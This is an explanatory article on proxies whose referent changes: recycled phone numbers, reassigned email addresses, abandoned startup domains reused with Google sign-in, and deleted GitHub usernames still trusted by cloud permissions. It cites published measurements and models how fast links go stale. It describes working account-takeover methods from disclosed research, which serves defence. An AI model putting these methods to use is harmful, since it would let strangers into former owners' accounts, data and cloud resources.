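# Identifiers whose referent changes after a system has learned them: reassignment, sharing, record errors and ontology identification

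## What does it mean for a proxy to change its referent?

A clinic sends a heart patient text messages about medication and diet. If the patient gives up the phone number and the phone company issues it to a new subscriber, the clinic's next message about the patient's medication goes to a stranger. Thakkar, Barry and colleagues (2016), who built the software for two trials of such messages, point out in *Design Considerations in Development of a Mobile Health Intervention Program* that this can breach a patient's confidentiality.

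Software and trained models usually identify a person or an object through a proxy, such as a phone number, an account, a device or a database row, and attach permissions, a purchase history or other data to that proxy. What they attach stays correct only while the proxy refers to the same thing, and often someone outside the system decides what it refers to. Several fields have encountered this problem separately. Operating-system designers treat it as a naming problem, machine-learning researchers mostly treat it as part of the study of changing data, and philosophers of language have argued for decades about how a name comes to denote something new. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, may have a related problem, in which an agent's own categories change and its goal may no longer refer to the intended thing.

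### Terms

A *proxy* is anything a system uses to stand for a person or object that it cannot observe directly. An *identifier* is a proxy that is a symbol, such as a number, a name or an address. The *issuer* is the body that hands out identifiers and can reassign them. The *referent* is the person or object the proxy stands for at a given time, and the *binding* is the link between the two at that time. *Learned state* is whatever the system has stored under the proxy: permissions, a history, a profile, or the trained parameters of a model. A *referent swap* is a change of referent while the proxy stays the same. In the clinic's case, the phone number is the proxy, the phone company is the issuer, the patient's file is the learned state, and the referent has changed from the patient to the stranger.

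"Binding" is a term from computer science. In *Naming and Binding of Objects*, Saltzer (1978) described a context as a mapping from names to objects. To bind a name is to arrange that the context maps it to a particular object, and to resolve a name is to use the context to find that object. Saltzer also distinguished contexts in which names never have to be reused from "limited contexts", which have room for only a few names and must reuse them. Phone numbers belong to a limited context. Lee and Narayanan explain in *Phone number recycling creates serious security and privacy risks* that the supply of valid ten-digit numbers is limited, and the US regulator instructs carriers to reissue disconnected ones. A swap therefore doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, because the numbering scheme depends on reusing numbers.

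A change of referent is easy to miss because it shows only over time. *On the Role of Identity in Surveillance* (Wang and Tucker, 2014) sorts the possible links between identifiers and entities into four kinds: one identifier for one entity, several identifiers for one entity, one identifier for several entities, and several for several. A recycled phone number links to one person on any given day but to several over a decade, so a clinic that confirmed on enrolment day that the number belonged to one patient was right only about that day.

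Names in ordinary language can also change their referent, without an issuer reassigning them. Lecture notes from the University of Washington summarise the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar". The name first referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and it became attached to the island. That change does little harm today, presumably because people's current beliefs about Madagascar come from the island. The clinic is in a worse position because everything in its file came from the previous referent.

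### The mixture behind a proxy

Let *z* be the proxy and *e* an entity that might be behind it. Let *x* be the circumstances the system has on record, such as the time of day and the text of the message, and *y* the outcome it wants to predict, such as whether a reply comes back. At time *t*,

$$p_t(y \mid x, z) = \sum_{e} P_t(e \mid z)\; p_t(y \mid x, e)$$

The left side describes how the proxy "behaves", which the system can estimate from its own data. On the right, $P_t(e \mid z)$ is the probability that entity *e* is behind the proxy at that time, and $p_t(y \mid x, e)$ describes how that entity behaves in circumstances $x$. The sum runs over every entity that might be behind the proxy, so the probabilities add up to one.

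This is the law of total probability with two simplifying assumptions. The first is that, given the entity, the proxy carries no further information about the outcome. The second is that the circumstances carry no information about who is present. This is often false. For example, if a family's television account is playing cartoons at four in the afternoon, the viewer is probably the child. When the second assumption fails, $P_t(e \mid x, z)$ replaces the first factor and the rest of the argument is unaffected.

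Suppose the patient answers 80% of the clinic's reminders and the stranger would answer 5%.

In *reassignment*, all the probability in the first factor moves at once from the patient to the stranger. The number's reply rate therefore falls from 80% to 5%, although neither person has changed. *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension* (Mills and Kucherawy, 2014), an internet mail standard, describes the reassignment of email addresses, as when a company gives a former employee's address to a new employee.

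In *sharing*, the first factor is spread over several entities at once. If the patient picks up the phone 60% of the time and a relative with the stranger's habits picks it up otherwise, the reply rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5%, or 50%, which is neither person's own rate. An undated help page from Zingit Solutions, which sells patient-messaging software, describes one consequence. The company's platform allows each phone number only once, so when two people share a phone and one stops coming in, the other's weekly visits keep updating the date of the last appointment, and the person who stopped never gets the reminder to return.

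A *record error* makes the first factor wrong from the start, or changes it later when somebody regroups the records. A clerk who mistypes one digit of a patient's mobile number links the patient's file to a stranger, which is why Thakkar and colleagues suggest making staff enter each number twice. Regrouping happens in entity resolution, which means deciding which records describe the same person or object. If a hospital wrongly merges two patients' files, the merged record stands for two people, even though both patients still have the same phones.

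In *concept drift*, the identifier keeps the same referent and only the referent's characteristics change. A patient who quits smoking is still the same patient at the same phone number, but the profile no longer fits. The earlier trial, TEXT ME, customised its messages only at the start, while the later one, TEXTMEDS, let participants who had quit ask for the smoking messages to stop at any point in the year. Some characteristics can also drift faster than others. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer people's interests from their online activity, found that users' broad interests stay fairly stable while the specific things they focus on change rapidly.

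Suppose instead that the patient loses interest and answers half of the reminders. The left side of the equation is 50%, as in the shared-phone case, so a statistical drift detector that monitors only the reply rate receives the same value in both cases.

The machine-learning literature often uses "concept drift" more broadly than this. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), "real drift" usually means a change in the distribution of outcomes given inputs, and "virtual drift" means a change in the distribution of the inputs alone. A swap is one cause of real drift in this sense, because the outcomes to expect under *z* have changed. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) comes closer to the mixture above. It treats drift as a change in a context variable accompanied by a change in the data, and the entity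 behind the proxy could be such a variable.

The narrower sense of drift, a change in the same referent, is worth keeping because drift and swaps call for different repairs. After drift, the system should update the profile, since the older data still describe the person in part and the permissions still belong to them. Updating is wrong after a swap because it blends two people's data into one profile and leaves the second person with the first person's permissions.

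A proxy can also change while its referent stays the same, which is the reverse of a swap. People replace passwords and phones, and a system that treated each replacement as a new person would discard learned state that was still valid. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for identifying both humans and long-running AI agents, requires that a change of credentials not silently replace the actor, and that a change in current records not alter who appears to have done something in the past. The second requirement also matters for swaps. If a clinic's log records consent to messages only by phone number, and staff look up whose number it is after it has been reassigned, they will attribute the patient's consent to a stranger.

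### Why nothing raises an alarm

A swap is *silent* when it produces no error, warning or change of format in the systems that use the proxy. Most swaps are silent because these systems check the proxy without checking its referent. The clinic's software finds a row for the phone number, the number has the right length, and the phone network delivers the message regardless of who has the phone.

Better validation of the same kind doesn't help much. Wayne HealthCare's *See Alerts for Mobile Phone Numbers that are Invalid* describes a feature of the clinic software athenaOne that checks in real time whether a mobile number can receive automated texts. The feature catches badly formatted numbers, landlines, and numbers no longer active on any network, but it does not text patients to ask whether the number is still theirs. A reassigned number therefore passes all these checks. The software could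 have flagged the number as inactive during the weeks when it was unassigned, but it can't once someone else has the number.

Carriers leave a disconnected number idle for some weeks before reissuing it, and texts sent to it during that time fail. These failures are the one good chance to notice that the owner has given up the number, because they stop once a new subscriber has it. A programme that texts four times a week should see them, but a dentist who texts once a year probably won't. Thakkar and colleagues recommend recording failed deliveries partly to spot participants who have changed their number, and *Technical Implementation of a Multi-Component, Text Message–Based Intervention*, on a programme for people with HIV, recommends following up on failures for much the same reason.

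There is also a structural reason. Saltzer (1993), in *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, describes a network table recording that a certain service runs on node 5. The table holds the one binding its designers expected to change. Everybody assumes that a second binding, between the service's name and the service itself, is permanent, so no single table holds it. It is spread over user programs, documentation and scribbled notes. Similarly, the clinic's database has a field linking the patient to a number, which staff can edit, but the carrier controls the link from the number to whoever answers it. When the carrier changes that link, the clinic's database stays the same.

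Security engineers list this pattern as a separate defect. MITRE's *CWE-386*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that rely on a constant name although "the reference can resolve to a different object over time". In a related and better-known weakness, a program checks a file and opens it by name a moment later, and an attacker can substitute another file between the two steps. With a phone number, the check happens at enrolment and the use may come years later, so the change does not have to happen quickly.

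Mills and Kucherawy describe the result for email as "the correct address but the wrong recipient", and note that senders might not know of the change. The new holder often does, as when Lee and Narayanan obtained recycled numbers and received login codes and calls from pharmacies meant for the previous owners. But new holders have few ways to explain why they want the messages to stop. If the new holder of a patient's number replies "STOP" to a clinic's messages, the clinic's software would most likely record that the patient has left the programme.

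### Stolen credentials and gamed measures

Credential theft can resemble a swap because the wrong person ends up behind the right password, but the rightful referent still exists, has a claim to the account, and can complain. The victim sees a strange payment or can't log in, and calls the bank, which cancels the password and restores the account. After a swap there is no earlier state to restore, because the patient gave up the number and the stranger holds it lawfully. The patient may not even know that the clinic still uses it.

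The distinction between an attack and a change of referent can blur. Lee and Narayanan describe attackers who deliberately acquire a recycled phone number because the previous owner's online accounts still list it for password recovery. The attacker intends theft, but the number's referent has changed. The attacker is now the subscriber, and any check on the number itself will confirm that.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. If the clinic rewarded its nurses for high reply rates, they might coax patients into answering "yes" to every reminder, and the replies would no longer be a good guide to whether anyone took the pills. The phone number would still reach the right patient. Writers on Goodhart's law usually use "proxy" to mean a measured quantity that stands in for a goal, such as the reply rate, whereas here it means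 a stand-in for a person or object. Removing the reward would probably restore much of the measure's value, but it would not fix a reassigned phone number, because the carrier was not responding to the clinic's incentives.

### How fast bindings go stale

Suppose that each binding has the same probability *r* of breaking in any given year, whatever its age. This is the *hazard rate*. A binding survives one year with probability 1 − *r* and *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the share of stale bindings after *t* years is

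$$S(t) = 1 - (1 - r)^t$$

If *r* is 5%, to take an illustrative figure, the stale share is 5% after one year, about 23% after five and about 40% after ten. The formula can also be used in the mixture equation, because (1 − *r*)^*t* is the probability that the original referent is still there when a system knows only the binding's age. If patients answer 80% of reminders and strangers answer 5%, the reply rate over the clinic's ten-year-old list is about 50%, which a manager could easily mistake for patients losing interest. The formula assumes that nobody confirms numbers with patients, since confirming a number resets its *t* to zero.

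A single constant *r* is a weak assumption. Suppose half of the numbers never change hands and each of the others has a 10% chance of changing hands every year. The average hazard in the first year is still 5%, but it then falls as the numbers that can change hands go stale. Only about 33% of the list is stale after ten years, and the share can never exceed 50%.

A related kind of change does occur at uneven rates in practice. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry of servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, over 89 days. Of the servers whose entries changed in the first half of that period, 31.2% changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of those that had not changed in the first. Descriptions of newly added servers were rewritten at roughly five to ten times the rate of older entries. A changed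 entry does not necessarily have a new referent, but if reassignment follows a similar pattern, a hazard rate estimated from long-standing bindings will be too low for recent ones.

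## What happens when a phone number passes to a new person?

US regulators publish enough figures to estimate roughly how often phone numbers are reassigned. In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, Lee and Narayanan (2021) measured what stays linked to phone numbers after people give them up.

### Why carriers reuse numbers

A US phone number consists of a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange code and four more digits. Neither code can begin with 0 or 1, so each has 800 possible values, which allows 800 × 800 × 10,000, or 6.4 billion, numbers. About a billion are in use, but not all of the rest are available, because carriers receive numbers in blocks and leave much of each block unused. Local telephone companies used to get 10,000 numbers at a time, even for a small town. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, now has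 most of these blocks split into blocks of 1,000. According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), customers use 61.7% of the numbers in these smaller blocks. If carriers had received blocks of 10,000 instead, the share would be 32.0%.

In a 2021 conference talk, Lee and Narayanan gave 2050 as the estimated date by which carriers will hold every available number. Running out would be expensive because, as the *Numbering White Paper* from NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, warns, every existing number would need two or four more digits, and many automated devices can handle only ten. The FCC therefore releases new blocks only when carriers need them and encourages carriers to reissue old numbers. In a proposal on robocalls, the FCC (2026) describes phone numbers as "a limited public resource" that belongs neither to the carriers nor to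 their customers, so a customer who gives up a number has no special claim to it afterwards, even after using it for twenty years.

Before reissuing a number, carriers must "age" it, or leave it idle, for at least 45 days. *Reminder of 45-Day Minimum Aging Period for Numbers* (2022), from NANPA, the administrator of the numbering plan, gives the maximum as 90 days for a number that belonged to a residential customer and 365 days for one that belonged to a business. The same limits were in force in March 2026. The aging period starts only when the customer permanently gives up the number or the carrier takes it back. Moving a number to another carrier doesn't start it, because the same person keeps the number.

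The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019) explains the 45-day minimum as 31 days for each month's disconnections to reach a central database, plus a two-week margin. The minimum has little to do with how long people need to update their accounts. Its purpose was to spare new subscribers from automated calls meant for someone else, and Lee and Narayanan note that the FCC appears not to have considered the other risks.

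Most numbers get a new subscriber soon after aging ends. Lee and Narayanan listed 2,449 numbers available at Verizon in September 2020, and a month later only 330 were still available. They estimate that someone takes an available number after about 1.2 months. With the aging period included, texts to a residential number fail for roughly 80 to 125 days. The dentist who texts once a year therefore has roughly a 22% to 34% chance of seeing a text fail before a stranger gets the number.

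Customers had trouble finding out how long a carrier leaves an old number idle before reassigning it. Lee and Narayanan called customer service at T-Mobile and Verizon 13 times each to ask. The answers ranged from one hour to one year at T-Mobile and from one week to four months at Verizon. The most common answer at both was 30 days, which is shorter than the legal minimum. After hearing about the study, both carriers published that period on their websites and added a reminder to update linked accounts.

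### What previous owners leave behind

For their main measurement, Lee and Narayanan opened prepaid accounts at Verizon and T-Mobile. In August and September 2020, they recorded the numbers that the carriers' websites offered to customers who wanted a new one. The websites did not show which numbers had previously had an owner, so the researchers inferred this from the spacing between available numbers. A new block contains long runs of consecutive available numbers, while in an older block they are scattered among numbers in use. Lee and Narayanan classed a block as likely recycled if no two available numbers in it were within ten of each other.

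They checked this rule with two people-search services, which compile personal details about individuals from the web. In the likely recycled blocks, the services had owner records for 96 of 159 Verizon numbers and 75 of 100 T-Mobile numbers. In samples of the same size from the other blocks, the services had records for 53 Verizon numbers and 44 T-Mobile numbers. So the rule does pick out recycled numbers, but many numbers in the apparently fresh blocks had previous owners too.

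The 259 numbers from the likely recycled blocks became the study's main sample. For each one, the researchers checked whether an account at Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal or Yahoo still listed it. For 171 of them, or 66%, at least one did. People-search services also had records for 171 numbers, though not all the same ones, and 215 numbers (83%) had either a record or an account. Lee and Narayanan count these 215 as recycled and open to at least one of three attacks:

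- The new holder learns who the previous owner was and impersonates them.
- The new holder takes over an account at a website that accepts a texted code as sufficient proof of identity.
- The new holder already has the previous owner's leaked password, and receives the texted code that would otherwise have protected the account.

For 100 of the 259 numbers, the researchers found both a linked account and an associated email address that had appeared in a password breach, which is what the last attack needs. They also found that 139 numbers were linked to an account with Google, Yahoo or AOL, all of which provide email. Whoever uses a reassigned number to get into the previous owner's mailbox can often reset the passwords of that person's other accounts, including ones that never had the phone number on file.

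These figures count exposed accounts, some of which might have withstood a takeover attempt. The researchers stopped as soon as a website confirmed that an account existed, so they don't know how many had text-message recovery turned on. They could be sure only about the 68 numbers linked to Yahoo or AOL accounts, because neither company offered a safer setting. The 66% also applies to numbers chosen because they looked recycled. The researchers estimate that a Verizon customer who picked an area code and exchange at random would get a recycled number about 42% of the time. That estimate treats every number in the apparently fresh blocks as new, so it is probably too low.

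Lee and Narayanan then looked at what a new subscriber receives without trying. They ran 20 phones for ten weeks, from November 2020 to January 2021, and gave each phone a different recycled number every week, for a total of 200 numbers. To protect the previous owners, they recorded only the time and sender of each call or text, and used the sender to infer what it was about. They classed 60 of the 1,491 calls and texts as sensitive, and these reached 19 of the 200 numbers (9.5%). Fourteen numbers received messages likely to contain personal information, from senders such as hospitals, schools and banks, and six received login codes, so one number must have received both.

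Lee and Narayanan call the result conservative, since a week is short and a sender's identity doesn't reveal everything. But the way they selected numbers biases the result upward. This part of the study included only numbers still listed on an account at one of the six websites, and people who haven't updated their number with Amazon probably haven't updated it with their pharmacy either. The weekly share for recycled numbers in general could be lower than 10%.

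The paper describes itself as the first systematic analysis of these attacks, and no later study seems to have repeated the measurement. *Security policy audits* (2022), a retrospective by the same researchers, uses the same sample. Repeating the measurement would now be harder, because Verizon changed its system in November 2020 to prevent anyone from listing all its available numbers. The percentages therefore describe two American carriers in 2020. They could be quite different in a country where aging periods are longer or fewer websites use texted codes.

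### How many bindings go stale

The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2018) puts the number of disconnections at about 35 million a year. Subscribers had more than 860 million numbers in use at the end of 2018, so the hazard rate *r* is about 35/860, or 4.1% a year. Using the formula for the stale share,

$$S(5) = 1 - (1 - 0.041)^5 \approx 0.19$$

If a clinic enrolled 1,000 patients and never checked their numbers again, about 190 of the numbers would be stale after five years.

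Assuming a single rate for every number is as weak here as before. The FCC describes callers who rotate through huge quantities of numbers to avoid spam filters, often using each one once or twice. One robocall operation used 474.8 million different numbers in under two years, 72% of them for a single call. When carriers assign numbers for such short periods, disconnections rise even though no patient has changed phones.

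The calculation also assumes that somebody else gets every disconnected number. The Verizon data suggest that this is roughly right.

Finally, it leaves out the many patients who would tell the clinic about a new number. Telling everyone is harder because the average user has 150 online accounts, according to an estimate that Lee and Narayanan cite. A clinic that sees its patients every month should do much better than 19%, but a shopping site that someone last used in 2019 may do no better.

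The 35 million figure is old and probably too low. It was already in circulation in 2017, when the FCC, according to the *July 2017 FCC Meeting Recap* (2017), was still asking how many numbers carriers reassign. The FCC's count of aging numbers gives a newer estimate. At the end of 2024, customers had 1,038 million numbers and another 72.3 million were aging. No number may age for more than a year, so if carriers follow the rule, all 72.3 million lost their owners during 2024. The hazard rate is then at least 7% a year, and the stale share after five years is about 30%.

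The minimum hazard rate for mobile numbers varies widely depending on who previously held the aging numbers. Carriers had 29.1 million mobile numbers aging and 523.7 million in use. If all the aging numbers had belonged to businesses, the hazard rate would be at least 5.6% a year. If they had all belonged to residential customers, whose numbers can age for at most 90 days, the aging numbers would have to turn over about four times a year, and the rate would be at least 22%.

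None of these is exactly the rate for people's own phones. The FCC's *Voice Telephone Services* counts 473 million retail voice connections in June 2025, fewer than half of the numbers that carriers report as assigned to users. The remaining numbers may be reassigned more or less often than a patient's mobile number. For US numbers as a whole, 19% after five years looks like an underestimate, but it could be too high for people who keep their numbers for a long time.

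### Harm to the new owner, the service and the previous owner

The new owner's problems are mostly nuisances, though some can be serious. Lee and Narayanan mention a journalist who changed numbers and was immediately flooded with a stranger's blood test results and spa bookings. They also cite a survey by McDonald and colleagues in which 72 of 195 participants (37%) reported bad experiences with recycled numbers. Some received calls and texts for the previous owner, and others couldn't add their number to an online service because an account there already used it. A previous owner can also cause such trouble deliberately by signing the number up for unwanted messages or accounts before giving it up.

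The service wastes money on calls to the wrong person and may also break the law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated calls and texts made without the recipient's consent, and the new owner hasn't given any. This liability is one reason the FCC set up a database in which callers can check whether a number has been disconnected. A service can also disclose the previous owner's information when the new owner calls it. Some credit-card companies' automated phone lines recognise the caller's number and announce account details without asking for anything else. A stranger who answers a clinic's appointment reminder could cancel the patient's appointment, and the clinic would record a normal reply from the patient's number.

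The previous owner has the most to lose. Login codes go to a number they no longer have, so they can lose access to their own accounts even if the new holder does nothing. They also miss calls they were expecting. If they changed their number to escape an abusive partner, the partner may acquire the old number and use it to impersonate them to mutual friends. Lee and Narayanan recommend "parking" an old number, which means moving it to a cheap service instead of cancelling it. This keeps the number out of circulation for as long as the owner pays for it, but it doesn't help someone who has already given the number up.

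Unlinking a number from every account also requires knowing which accounts have it. James (2026) reported in *Google is quietly linking your phone number to other Android accounts* that Google is probably using a phone's number across all the Google accounts on that phone, without the owner realising.

A service may restore a full chat history to whoever holds the number. Keverenge (2026), in *Garmin Messenger is placing too much trust in SMS verification*, describes a case from October 2026 involving Garmin Messenger, an app that hikers and other travellers use to send messages and share their location. A user installed the app on a second phone, entered their existing number and typed in a texted code. Their entire chat history appeared without a Garmin account password. The second phone also began sending and receiving messages, and the app offered no obvious way to see or disconnect other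 phones using the account.

The same person controlled both phones, so nobody has shown that the new owner of a recycled number could read the old owner's chats. But the app asked only for things a new owner would have. Garmin's support staff reportedly said the app was working as designed and agreed to review the findings. The company had not confirmed a flaw or announced a fix when Keverenge's article appeared on 29 October. Uninstalling the app does not unlink the number, so anyone about to give up a number has to delete the Messenger account from inside the app first.

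## How do abandoned accounts, domains and project names pass trust to a new holder?

Carriers reissue phone numbers because they would otherwise run out. Email addresses, internet domains and the names of software projects are far more plentiful, but many of them also become available again once their owner closes an account or stops paying. Trust then passes to a new holder in four steps:

1. Someone registers a name with an issuer and uses it at a *relying service*, which is any system that stores data or permissions under a name it doesn't control.
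2. The holder gives up the name and the issuer makes it available again. The relying service keeps what it has stored.
3. A newcomer registers the name, usually quite legally.
4. The newcomer presents the name to the relying service, which finds a match and gives the newcomer whatever access the previous holder had.

The issuer, the relying service and the previous holder could each prevent this, but none of them is well placed to do so. The issuer knows that the name has changed hands but not where people have used it, and the relying service has no record of the change. The previous holder may have forgotten the account, or may be a bankrupt company with no staff left to close it. The loss falls on the previous holder, or on people whose data the previous holder stored. They often get no notice, because the service sends security warnings to the address on file, which now belongs to the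 new holder.

### Recycled email addresses

On 12 June 2013, Yahoo announced that it would take back IDs whose users had not logged in for over a year and offer them to new users from 15 July, according to Ask Bob Rankin's *What Happens to Inactive Email Accounts?*. A Yahoo ID could also serve as an email address. The Next Web (2013) reported that applicants listed the names they wanted and that Yahoo planned to email them a link for claiming one within 48 hours.

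Many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, which is safe only if the address still belongs to the person who signed up. The network company Cisco objected that dropping this assumption put "an onerous burden" on developers, who would have to redesign their password resets. Yahoo promised to notify shops, banks and social networks about the IDs it might recycle.

Yahoo also supported the email header that Mills and Kucherawy's standard describes. A sender such as Facebook uses the header to give the date when it last confirmed the address, and Yahoo returns the message if the current holder took over the username after that date. MarTech's *Yahoo Opens Wishlist For Inactive Usernames, Hopes To Avoid Identity Cataclysm* pointed out that the scheme was voluntary and that many small sites might never hear of it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advised companies to ask for a second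 piece of identification, such as a secret code or a phone number, before resetting a password, although phone numbers can also pass to a new holder.

New holders of Yahoo addresses soon received other people's flight confirmations, receipts, court documents and funeral announcements, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Yahoo said that only a "very small number of users" had reported such mail. This is weak evidence that the problem was rare because, as Techlicious noted, few people complain to their email provider about getting a stranger's mail. Yahoo then announced a "Not My Email" button to make reporting easier.

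Microsoft had been doing the same thing with less publicity. Under its terms, users who did not sign in at least every 270 days risked losing their accounts. The Next Web's *Microsoft can recycle your Outlook.com email address if your account becomes inactive* (2013) reported that anyone could register the address 360 days after its deletion, which the terms did not mention.

Microsoft has since stopped recycling Outlook addresses. In March 2026 a forum user, E58 (2026), asked in *Is it possible to recover an Outlook account that I manually closed* whether anyone could recreate an Outlook address closed in 2022, to which Google was still sending login codes for E58's Gmail account. A Microsoft moderator replied that Microsoft does not recycle Outlook addresses, so no one, including E58, could register it again. Slipstick Systems' *Microsoft Account Aliases vs. Separate Accounts*, a guide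 last reviewed in September 2026, describes the same rule for addresses that users remove from an account. The policy left E58 locked out of Gmail, but under the old policy a stranger could have received the login codes.

Microsoft (2019) and Google both reserve the right to close or delete an account after two years without use, so an owner can lose a dormant mailbox. Google doesn't let anyone register a Gmail address that somebody has used before, even if the original account is gone.

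Yahoo's present practice is less clear. Ask Leo!'s *How do I cancel a Yahoo email account?* quotes an undated notice in which Yahoo tells departing users that it may give their ID to someone else because names are limited. IONOS's *Can I delete my Yahoo account?* gives a similar warning. Neither indicates how often this happens. Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company whose customers use Yahoo's mail service, says that Yahoo also deletes the contents of mailboxes unused for 12 months. This keeps a new holder from reading the old messages, but it does not protect accounts that the previous owner opened elsewhere with the address.

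### Signing in as a former employee

Google can retire a Gmail address because it controls gmail.com, but it can't retire addresses at a customer's own domain. If a company stops renewing its domain, anyone can buy the domain and create any address there, including those of former employees.

In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey, the head of the security company Truffle Security, published a demonstration of what such a buyer could do with the "Sign in with Google" button. When someone presses that button on a site such as the messaging service Slack, Google sends the site a signed token containing several *claims*, or statements about the user. Three of them matter here:

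- `email` is the user's email address.
- `hd`, for "hosted domain", is the domain of the user's organisation.
- `sub`, for "subject", is a long number that identifies the user's Google account.

Many services look up the account by the `email` claim. Some also use `hd` to admit anyone from a given company to its workspace. Ayrey explains in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* that someone who buys an abandoned domain, sets it up with Google again and recreates a former employee's address gets a token with the same `email` and `hd` as before. Google's signature on the token is genuine, and a service that checks only those two claims cannot distinguish the buyer from the former employee.

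Ayrey bought one defunct startup's domain and got into former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several HR systems, which held tax documents, pay stubs and social security numbers. He couldn't read the employees' old emails because the new Google accounts started empty. A buyer doesn't need to know who worked at the company, because some services admit anyone with an address at the right domain and then list their members. The buyer can recreate each listed address and use it to enter more services.

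Ayrey's estimate of the scale begins with Crunchbase, a database of companies, where he found over 100,000 domains of failed startups available to buy. He then supposed that each startup had employed ten people over its lifetime and used ten online services:

$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times 10 = 10 \text{ million accounts}$$

Only the number of domains comes from data. The result is a number of accounts, which on the same assumptions belong to about a million people. Ayrey also says half of startups use Google for their email, but the calculation leaves this out. Kaspersky's *Attack on Google OAuth using abandoned domains* includes this share and arrives at hundreds of thousands of people and millions of accounts.

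Both estimates assume that the services identify people by email and keep accounts open after customers stop paying. Ayrey tested this on one domain. A commenter in *Google’s OAuth login doesn’t protect against purchasing a failed startup domain*, an online discussion from 2025, reported a similar experience after buying a defunct company's assets with its investors' agreement. The commenter got access to every service the company had used, and to old private messages on Slack, by creating a new Google account for the domain and resetting passwords. Nearly all of those services had been threatening to close the accounts for nonpayment. Accounts can therefore remain open after a company fails, but neither case shows how many still exist when a stranger buys the domain a year or two later.

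### Does a stable identifier already solve the problem?

Google says services should identify users by `sub`. Its developer documentation, *OpenID Connect*, describes `sub` as unique to an account, unchanging and never reused, and warns against using `email` as the main identifier. Warren Parad of Authress, a company that sells login software, wrote a rebuttal to Ayrey, *Are millions of accounts vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw?* He explains that if a buyer recreates an employee's address, Google gives the new account a different `sub`, so a service that checks `sub` will refuse access.

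Ayrey had already objected that `sub` is unreliable in practice. He quotes an unnamed engineer at a major technology company who said that it changed in about 0.04% of sign-ins with Google, which affected hundreds of the company's users in one week. At that rate, one in 2,500, someone who signed in once every working day would have their `sub` change about once in ten years, and a service that relied strictly on `sub` would then fail to match them to their existing account.

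The figure comes from one anonymous engineer, and nobody seems to have published data that would confirm or refute it. *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes* reports that Google told SecurityWeek it had no evidence against `sub` being unique and immutable. A participant in the online discussion suggested that the engineer and Google could both be right, because companies' staff-management software may sometimes delete a Google account and recreate it, in which case the new account correctly gets a new `sub`.

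If that is what happened, the service still can't tell a returning employee from a stranger who has bought the domain, because both arrive with a familiar email address and an unfamiliar `sub`. Instead of letting them all in or locking them all out, it could ask for further proof of identity, which seems practical at one sign-in in 2,500.

Old software choices are another reason services rely on email. Auth0, whose software many websites use to handle logins, identifies Google Workspace users by email unless the developer selects a different setting. According to Auth0's *Configuration During Domain Change with Google*, developers can choose that setting only when they first create the connection. However, the security company SlashID notes that the underlying standard treats only `sub` and the issuer's name as authoritative.

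Ayrey had asked Google for two permanent identifiers, one for each user and one for each organisation's workspace. `sub` is supposed to be the first, but it can't serve as the second. If a service admits anyone whose `hd` is example.com, a buyer of that domain can create an account for an employee who never existed and sign in. The service has no earlier `sub` to compare, so the account looks like a new employee's. Google instructs developers to check `hd` when they restrict access to members of a domain, and its documentation lists no claim that distinguishes the domain's old organisation from its new one.

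Google changed its position several times. Ayrey reported the problem on 30 September 2024, and two days later Google closed the report, saying it wouldn't fix the problem. Google reopened the report on 19 December, ten days after a security conference accepted Ayrey's talk. It paid him $1,337 and said it was working on a fix. After he published, Google said no fix was necessary, but it updated its documentation to tell developers more plainly to use `sub`.

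In April 2026 Google gave developers another reason to follow that advice. Reimers, Steier and Strickland (2026), who work at Google, explain in *Supporting Google Account username change in your app* that users in the United States can now change their Gmail address and keep the same account. A service that identifies people by email may then fail to recognise a user and create a duplicate account. The old address stays attached to the user's account, so no stranger can take it. Reimers and colleagues repeat that `sub` will not change but don't discuss the 0.04% figure.

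Google's advice therefore looks right for existing accounts, if services have a procedure for the occasional mismatch. Ayrey's request for a workspace identifier is still justified for rules that admit every account at a domain.

### Deleted projects with cloud permissions

Even the `sub` claim is only as stable as the issuer makes it. Google's tokens use a number that Google never reuses, but until recently, tokens from GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, used text made up of names that other people could register.

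GitHub runs automated jobs, called workflows, which test a project's code and install it on servers. Companies often rent these servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, so the workflow needs permission to use the company's cloud account. Developers used to store a password for this. Now a workflow can request a short-lived signed token from GitHub, and the cloud provider compares the token's `sub` field with the value the company trusts.

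That `sub` began with the project owner's username and the project's name. In an example from *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026), a company deletes the project "payment-service" and the GitHub user "corp-payments" that owned it, but forgets to remove the permission from its AWS account. GitHub makes deleted and abandoned usernames available again after a waiting period. An attacker can then register "corp-payments", create a project called "payment-service", and run a workflow in it. GitHub issues a genuine token with the expected `sub`, and AWS lets the attacker do everything the old project was allowed to do.

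Skverer works for Astrix, a company that monitors cloud accounts for its customers and can therefore see their settings. He took all the AWS and Azure permissions that trusted GitHub's tokens, extracted the GitHub usernames in them, and checked whether each username still had an owner. He found that 14% of the usernames in AWS and 24% of those in Azure were free to register. He gives no equivalent percentage for Google Cloud.

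These are percentages of usernames. Each deleted username had, on average, more than 12 cloud identities (sets of permissions) that trusted one of its projects. Skverer doesn't say how many usernames he checked, and Astrix's customers may not be typical companies, so the size of the problem could be quite different elsewhere.

He also found that about 8% of the identities were affected, regardless of their age. This doesn't fit the simple formula for stale bindings, under which older bindings should be stale more often. Perhaps most projects that are abandoned are abandoned early, or companies eventually remove old permissions. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

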